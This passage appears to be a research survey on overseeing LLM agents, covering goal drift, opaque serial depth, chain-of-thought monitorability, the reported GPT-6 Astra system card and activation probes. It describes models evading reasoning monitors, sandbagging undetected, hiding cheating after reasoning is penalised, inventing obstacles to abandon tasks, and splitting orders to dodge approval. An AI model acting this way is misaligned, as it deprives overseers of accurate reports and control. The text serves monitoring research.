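A supervisor could also ask the agent directly. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a debugger that pauses a simulation between encounters so that an agent can be questioned about its beliefs. The questions and answers stay out of the shared record, so they don't influence what the agents do next. The software also lets researchers fork a run.

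Their simulation followed a child who suddenly developed psychiatric symptoms after an infection. Agents playing different medical specialists disagreed over whether the infection was the cause, as real specialists do. Researchers could change seven things, including the documents an agent read beforehand, the laboratory results, the order of the encounters and the wording of the question about the agent's beliefs.

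The paediatrician agent gave these answers about an infectious cause:

| Encounter | Original run | After reading a bulletin | Original run, different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sceptical | Sceptical | Sceptical |
| 3 | Sceptical | Neutral | Sceptical |
| 15 | Neutral | Believes | Believes |

The researchers had invented the bulletin, in which a professional body now recognised the syndrome as a research focus. In the last column, they asked the agent for its leading diagnosis and then for its view of that diagnosis. Changing the question changed the final answer as much as the new evidence did. A supervisor who asked only once could easily mistake an effect of her wording for the agent's settled view.

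The order of encounters also mattered. Across six orderings, each run three times, the paediatrician became more convinced when a rheumatologist came early. Most other attempts to change the agents' assumptions had little effect. The neurologist kept wrongly citing one study as refuting an infectious cause. This assumption came from the model's training and the role it was playing, and no stored belief recorded it.

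Moore and colleagues measured what agents said about the case, so their results don't show whether a changed answer would have changed the treatment. Mouseli and Moayedi's findings are a reason not to assume it would. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to give the outdated value when asked about a lock, and its answers and actions depended on different parts of the prompt. The clinic's manager can quickly find something worth testing by asking the agent whether supplier B is reliable, but should then change L1 and check the orders. The reasoning a model writes before it acts has a similar weakness, because it can leave out what drove the decision.

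### Goals that lose their influence over a long run

An agent may follow a record on the first call and neglect it on the fiftieth. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. The clinic's agent might keep comparing glove prices long after it has enough information to order.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested models from 2025 in a trading simulation that Arike and colleagues had designed. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed it to reduce emissions. They measured drift as:

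- drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its money in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Every newer model's score stayed at or near zero over 30 steps, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from its goal. Several continued its behavior even though the original goal was still in the prompt, and some identified the right goal but didn't fully pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. Most models recovered in a second simulation, set in an emergency room, so the effect depends on the setting.

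Another of their experiments is almost the same as a supervisor editing G1. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions, without announcing the change, and let the same model continue for 10 more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version with extended reasoning mostly switched.

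Anyone reading the store would have seen the new goal and assumed the agent was pursuing it, but the old transcript seems to have influenced the agent more. A prompt built only from current records would avoid that conflict, unless the agent's saved lessons still reflected the old goal. A note announcing the change might also help, but this experiment didn't test one.

Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed the goal reliably only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. G1 is similarly unclear about boxes on order.

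Models may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules near the start of a long session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included a required incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed data showed this difference, and Gemma 4 31B hardly broke any rules. An auditor who saw the required number in every reply might wrongly conclude that the agent was still following all its instructions.

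The models kept following the rules when the rules were restated before compliance dropped, and a system that builds prompts from a database can restate them on every call. In Gamage's tests, the decline in compliance correlated with the amount of text in the prompt, not the number of turns, which is another reason to keep assembled prompts short.

Keeping the prompt short may not stop other kinds of decline. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured task success instead of obedience to rules, and found that each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%, or about 50% with compressed context. The decline seems to come from carrying out many steps that depend on one another, and compression probably removes details that later steps need.

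A test of R1 on a fresh prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the clinic's agent will behave at the end of a busy week. The manager should repeat the test on copies of prompts saved from late in a long run, raise the limit from $500 to $600 in one set of copies, and check whether the agent still asks before placing a $550 order.

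## What stays hidden when the model reasons opaquely?

If the agent asks before placing a $550 order when the limit is $500, and goes ahead when the limit is $600, the manager knows that R1 affects what the agent does. She still doesn't know how the model got from the prompt to the order, or what else influenced it.

### Between the prompt and the answer

Suppose the log for one morning holds the complete prompt and this answer: "Order 100 boxes from supplier A. It is cheaper, and stock will last until they arrive." To produce it, software splits the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The network's layers transform these numbers in turn, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass, and this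 answer takes about twenty.

Very different computations could leave the same log. The model might have compared prices and delivery times, consistent with its answer. It might instead have picked the supplier listed first, or followed a preference left over from training, and then produced a reason to fit the choice. A clinic running an open model on its own computers could also save every number the model computes, but nobody could work out from billions of them why it chose that supplier.

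The model that placed the order also wrote the stated reason, and nothing ensures that this reason describes the computation that chose the supplier. Researchers call written reasoning unfaithful when it omits or misstates what produced the answer. Storing the reason can make this worse. In Springdrift, a model writes a reflection after each cycle, and another call turns it into records. If the reflection gives price as the reason, later prompts will probably present that as an established fact, and auditors will probably read it as one. A label such as "agent's stated reason" would at least show that it is the model's own account.

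*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) separates two things people often mean by transparency. Variable transparency means understanding snapshots of a model's state, and algorithmic transparency means being able to work out from those snapshots how the model reached its output. B1, G1, R1 and L1 are good snapshots of what the agent had to work with, but they don't explain the process between them.

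### Counting the steps that pass through no text

A model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work in one forward pass. For a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results as text and read them back, which is the main reason to expect hard reasoning to be visible. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this idea as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable step.

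They treat the computation as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers, and count only operations that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. The definition is:

- opaque serial depth = the largest value of depth(f_u) over all readable points u

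Here f_u is the function that computes u from the readable points before it. Its depth is the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes it. Without the size limit, a huge lookup table could give any answer in a few steps. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is too hard, so the published figures are upper bounds on depth.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, it is 11,662. Each token the model writes is readable, so the count restarts with each one. If the model instead reasoned for 1,000 steps in a form nobody could read, the bound would be nearly 12 million.

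The result depends on which points count as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to the user. They suggest two tests, both of which require judgement: whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given point alone, and whether training pushed it to resemble human writing.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose stricter rules. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), an output counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

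- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code.
- Almost every token it can contain got its meaning from that training.
- Nobody has since trained the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

For a standard model, their measure of depth is roughly L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17), where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and 131,072 tokens of text, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, but doubling the length of the text would add only 60.

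A developer can calculate this score before training a model, because the rules ignore how ordinary training later changes the writing. Even badly garbled reasoning counts as readable. So a low score means that long reasoning has to pass through text, though people may not understand that text.

A low score also doesn't rule out hidden reasons for simple choices. Sheffield and colleagues worry mainly about tasks that need a lot of planning, such as setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company. Choosing between two suppliers is much easier, and in any current model a bias could probably determine the choice within a single forward pass.

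### DiffusionGemma, with two depths

Most language models write one token at a time. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, starts with a "canvas" of random tokens and revises all of them together, up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector (a list of numbers) that blends the tokens it considers likely. Engels and colleagues calculated its depth with and without counting these intermediate states as readable, and compared it with the ordinary model it came from:

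| Model | Intermediate states | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | None | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Counted as readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma | Counted as unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the highest figure would normally be about a third as large.

To find out which verdict was fairer, Engels and colleagues reduced the vectors to the tokens that the model gave a probability above 3%. The model's scores on mathematics, science and programming tests didn't fall. They then examined those tokens for 800 real user prompts. Even in the earliest revisions, over 85% matched or resembled a token at or near the same position in the final text. The vectors seem to hold mostly rough guesses at the answer.

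Some reasoning did disappear from the final text. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". If the clinic's agent ran on such a model, a log of final answers would lack steps the model needed, so the harness would have to save the intermediate canvases too.

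In tests, a second model could infer about as much from DiffusionGemma's text as from Gemma 4's. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma writes long answers in several canvases and reads each finished canvas as ordinary text before starting the next.

Under Redwood's rules, DiffusionGemma has high depth because the vectors aren't text. Sheffield and colleagues also expect reading such vectors to work less well in larger models. The two groups disagree more about classification than about the experiment. The lower figure, 1.1, is what the present model seemed to need on these tests, while 28.6 is how much unreadable work the design allows. The released model still passes on the full vectors, and Engels and colleagues warn that a lot of further reinforcement learning could make such states much more opaque. An operator who relied on the lower figure would have to repeat the tests for each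 new version.

### Memories kept as text and memories kept as vectors

The same calculation gives one of the better arguments for a text store. Suppose one call to the clinic's model has a depth of 5,160, and the agent makes 1,000 calls, each building on the last. If only text passes between calls, the longest unreadable chain is still 5,160. If each call instead reads vectors from memory and writes back new ones computed from them, the chain could reach 5.16 million and would keep growing with further calls.

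Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that no bound based on the model's size and the length of its text can cover a memory of this kind. Counting the calls would give a bound, but it would be too high to be reassuring. Sheffield and colleagues reach the same result for agents that pass vectors to one another. They find slow loops through memory less worrying than fast loops within a single answer, and they discuss a looser definition that would permit very slow loops, such as one step per day or week.

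Text breaks up the chain only if there is no way around it. An agent that saves a readable lesson and a vector together still has the unreadable path through the vector. Several common components need separate treatment:

- **Embeddings used for search** add little to the chain if the software uses them only to pick records, since the model then receives the records as text.
- **An ordinary KV cache** adds no depth, because the server can recompute it from the text, though a cache kept after a rollback can still carry removed content.
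- **Encrypted items**, like those in Codex, depend on what is inside. Encrypted text adds no depth, because somebody with the key can read it, but that doesn't help a clinic without the key.

A readable record can also carry a meaning that readers miss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, in theory, models of the standard design can hide information undetectably in ordinary-looking text. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a test in which a second model paraphrases the first model's reasoning at frequent intervals. If the first model still works equally well, it probably wasn't relying on a hidden code in the exact wording. The clinic could test its store the same way, by having a model reword every record and checking whether the orders change. This would miss a conclusion that the agent reached through hidden reasoning and then recorded in plain words.

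### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

The most prominent recent case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can judge the model's behaviour from its written reasoning. The card also includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
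| Followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI) | 60.9% | 16.1% |
| Followed such an instruction (AISI) | 93% | 48% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time with no written reasoning (AISI) | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

The first row covers reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The still older GPT-5.5 scored 1.7% at that length. The instructions were harmless, such as to use only lowercase letters. In one example, the user asked a history question and told the model to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning, then answered correctly. A model with this much control over its reasoning text could also keep incriminating thoughts out of it. A few months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI had described models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for monitoring.

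The last row matters more for an agent like the clinic's. If a model can do half an hour's mathematics without writing anything down, it can also compare two suppliers without visible reasoning. AISI warns that the figure may be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

Most of the drop in ordinary conditions came from short reasoning that left out what the monitor needed, and Astra wrote little or no reasoning more often than Sol did. The gap mostly closed when the two models wrote similar amounts, but it remained in two of the test settings. In those settings, OpenAI had added something to the prompt that shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what the card calls an "independent-looking rationale". As with the clinic, the log in these controlled tests contained the prompt that affected the decision, but the stated reason left out the connection.

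OpenAI also told the model to evade its monitors. Astra was much better at this than Sol, especially when the monitor had access only to the reasoning. It could also deliberately underperform without detection when told to. Monitors that also had access to the actions caught nearly all attempts in several tests, but they were bad at detecting deliberate underperformance, which looks like ordinary failure.

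One result supports the argument from depth. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that it could solve only by writing out its reasoning, and told it to solve them secretly during a programming job. A monitor with access to the full record always detected this. So Astra doesn't seem able to hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, although it can now do a good deal without written reasoning.

An outside auditor may see even less of the reasoning than OpenAI does. Customers receive summaries of the reasoning, and AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

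OpenAI released Astra partly because other tests suggested that it was better behaved than Sol. In a simulation based on over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI acknowledges that Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, which makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

#### The dispute over its design

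Press reports said Astra is a looped transformer, a model that runs its layers more than once before producing each token. Running all the layers k times multiplies the opaque serial depth by k. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model that runs 60 layers twice could have about the same depth as one with 120 ordinary layers, so we can't infer Astra's depth just from a report that it is looped.

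OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). He also said that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

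These replies don't rule out part of the critics' concern. If Sol had 0.7 times GPT-4's depth and Astra had 1.9 times, Pachocki's statement would be true and Astra would still be 2.7 times as deep as its predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues think an increase of two or three times is possible. The card's statement also covers control over written reasoning, which is separate from how much the model can do without writing. Publishing both models' depths would resolve most of this.

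Both sides had agreed on the underlying problem. According to TNW, they were among the roughly forty researchers behind *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). That paper explains why written reasoning is useful to a monitor. Training rewards the final answer and doesn't grade the reasoning directly, so the reasoning can contain things the model has learned not to put in its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

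### What makes models harder to monitor

Two months after the release, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes. It measured what models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Both are indirect measures of monitorability, and OpenAI calls them imperfect.

| Factor | Effect |
|---|---|
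| Better prediction of text after initial training | More ability without written reasoning |
| Some changes of architecture | More ability without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can give more control over written reasoning |
| Training on text from other models | Can give more control over written reasoning |

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The first row is the most discouraging because the purpose of initial training is to make models better at predicting text. A developer could avoid an unusual architecture but is unlikely to choose to make a worse model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link and asks all frontier developers to publish their own figures.

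Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's own answer. The stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade one. It improved monitorability in three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It is unclear whether it would work on a model like Astra, whose reasoning is often short because it needs so little.

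### Poor work without a stated reason

A model could also do poor work without saying why. An agent reluctant to help with a research task could refuse openly, or it could abandon a working solution, invent an obstacle and report that it failed.

Monitors might miss deliberate mistakes. OpenAI told both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to get some questions wrong on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught under 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, the test shows that it can hide such mistakes from this kind of monitor, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

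A complete log of the research task would show an agent trying something and failing, which is common. To find a pattern, a supervisor would have to give the agent matched tasks with different stated purposes and compare many results, much as the clinic's manager did with L1. A store could also spread the damage. If an agent saved an invented obstacle as a belief, later calls would receive it as a fact, and an honest model might give up on the task for what looked like a good reason.

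### What happens when training penalises written reasoning

Developers might want to penalise a model for bad intentions they find in its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) tried this with a model that cheated on programming tasks. The model learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning and went on cheating. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had greatly improved. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting this kind of strong pressure on written reasoning.

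The effect may depend on how strong the penalty is. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training and found no clear loss of monitorability. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability.

#### Could the same happen to a store?

Those results concern reasoning text, and extending them to saved records is an inference. Suppose a developer trains the clinic's model with a penalty whenever it saves a record such as "Split large orders so that nobody has to approve them". The model writes its records as text, just as it writes its reasoning, so training could teach it to stop writing such records while it goes on splitting orders.

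How much a penalty would hide probably depends on what the agent needs to save. As with hidden plans, the agent has to save facts it learned while running, but it can form a motive or a general habit again on each call. A penalty might therefore remove the records that best explain the agent's behaviour and leave the ordinary facts.

Correcting a record in a running agent is much less risky, because the edit doesn't change the weights. The risk returns if the developer later trains on the clinic's corrections or chooses between versions of the agent by how clean their stores look. An agent that learns from saved feedback might also adapt without training, if the feedback shows which entries people reject.

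Penalising the split orders and leaving the record alone would be safer, although Sheffield and colleagues warn that pressure on a model's outputs can also affect its reasoning. A developer could also try applying a version of Bakker and Anwar's reward to the store, rewarding the model for saving records that help predict what it does next. Both suggestions need testing.

### Reading the network as well as the store

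OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says its results show the need for auditing methods beyond reading the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, argued that OpenAI had no promising backup plan. By late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

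A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in a network's activations. (Zheng and colleagues used one to find the step where an agent's run went wrong.) With a store, there is something definite to compare its reading with. For L1, the clinic could try this:

1. Write several hundred varied prompts, half describing a supplier that delivers late and half describing one that delivers on time.
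2. Run the model on each prompt and save its activations just before it names a supplier.
3. Train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and test it on new suppliers and new wording.
4. On a real order, compare the probe's reading for supplier B with L1.

If L1 records a late delivery but the probe's reading is "reliable", the model may have failed to take in the record, something else in the prompt may have outweighed it, or the probe may be wrong. With 50 calls a day and four records per call, a probe that errs 2% of the time would raise about four false alarms daily. That would be too many for a busy manager, so she might reserve the check for expensive orders.

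Agreement wouldn't prove that the model used the information that supplier B was late, because the activations can contain that information even if the model doesn't use it in choosing. A model can likewise recall a user's allergy and then plan a picnic that ignores it. The manager would still have to change L1 and see whether the orders change. But the probe can check every live call, whereas the experiment needs many repeated calls for each record.

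The clinic can do this only with a model whose activations it can see. With a commercial model, the clinic would depend on the provider to run the probe and report the result. Using the probe's alarms as a training penalty could also teach the model to avoid detection by the probe, much as penalising written reasoning can teach it to hide cheating.

Probes detect only what somebody thought to look for. Natural language autoencoders, which Sheffield and colleagues describe as retrained copies of a model that explain the original's activations in ordinary language, are more open-ended. One might reveal a preference for supplier B that no record mentions. But its explanation is also written by a model, and could be convincing but wrong. The manager could check for the preference by swapping the suppliers' names in a saved prompt. Sheffield and colleagues don't expect such methods to be ready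 to replace written reasoning soon.
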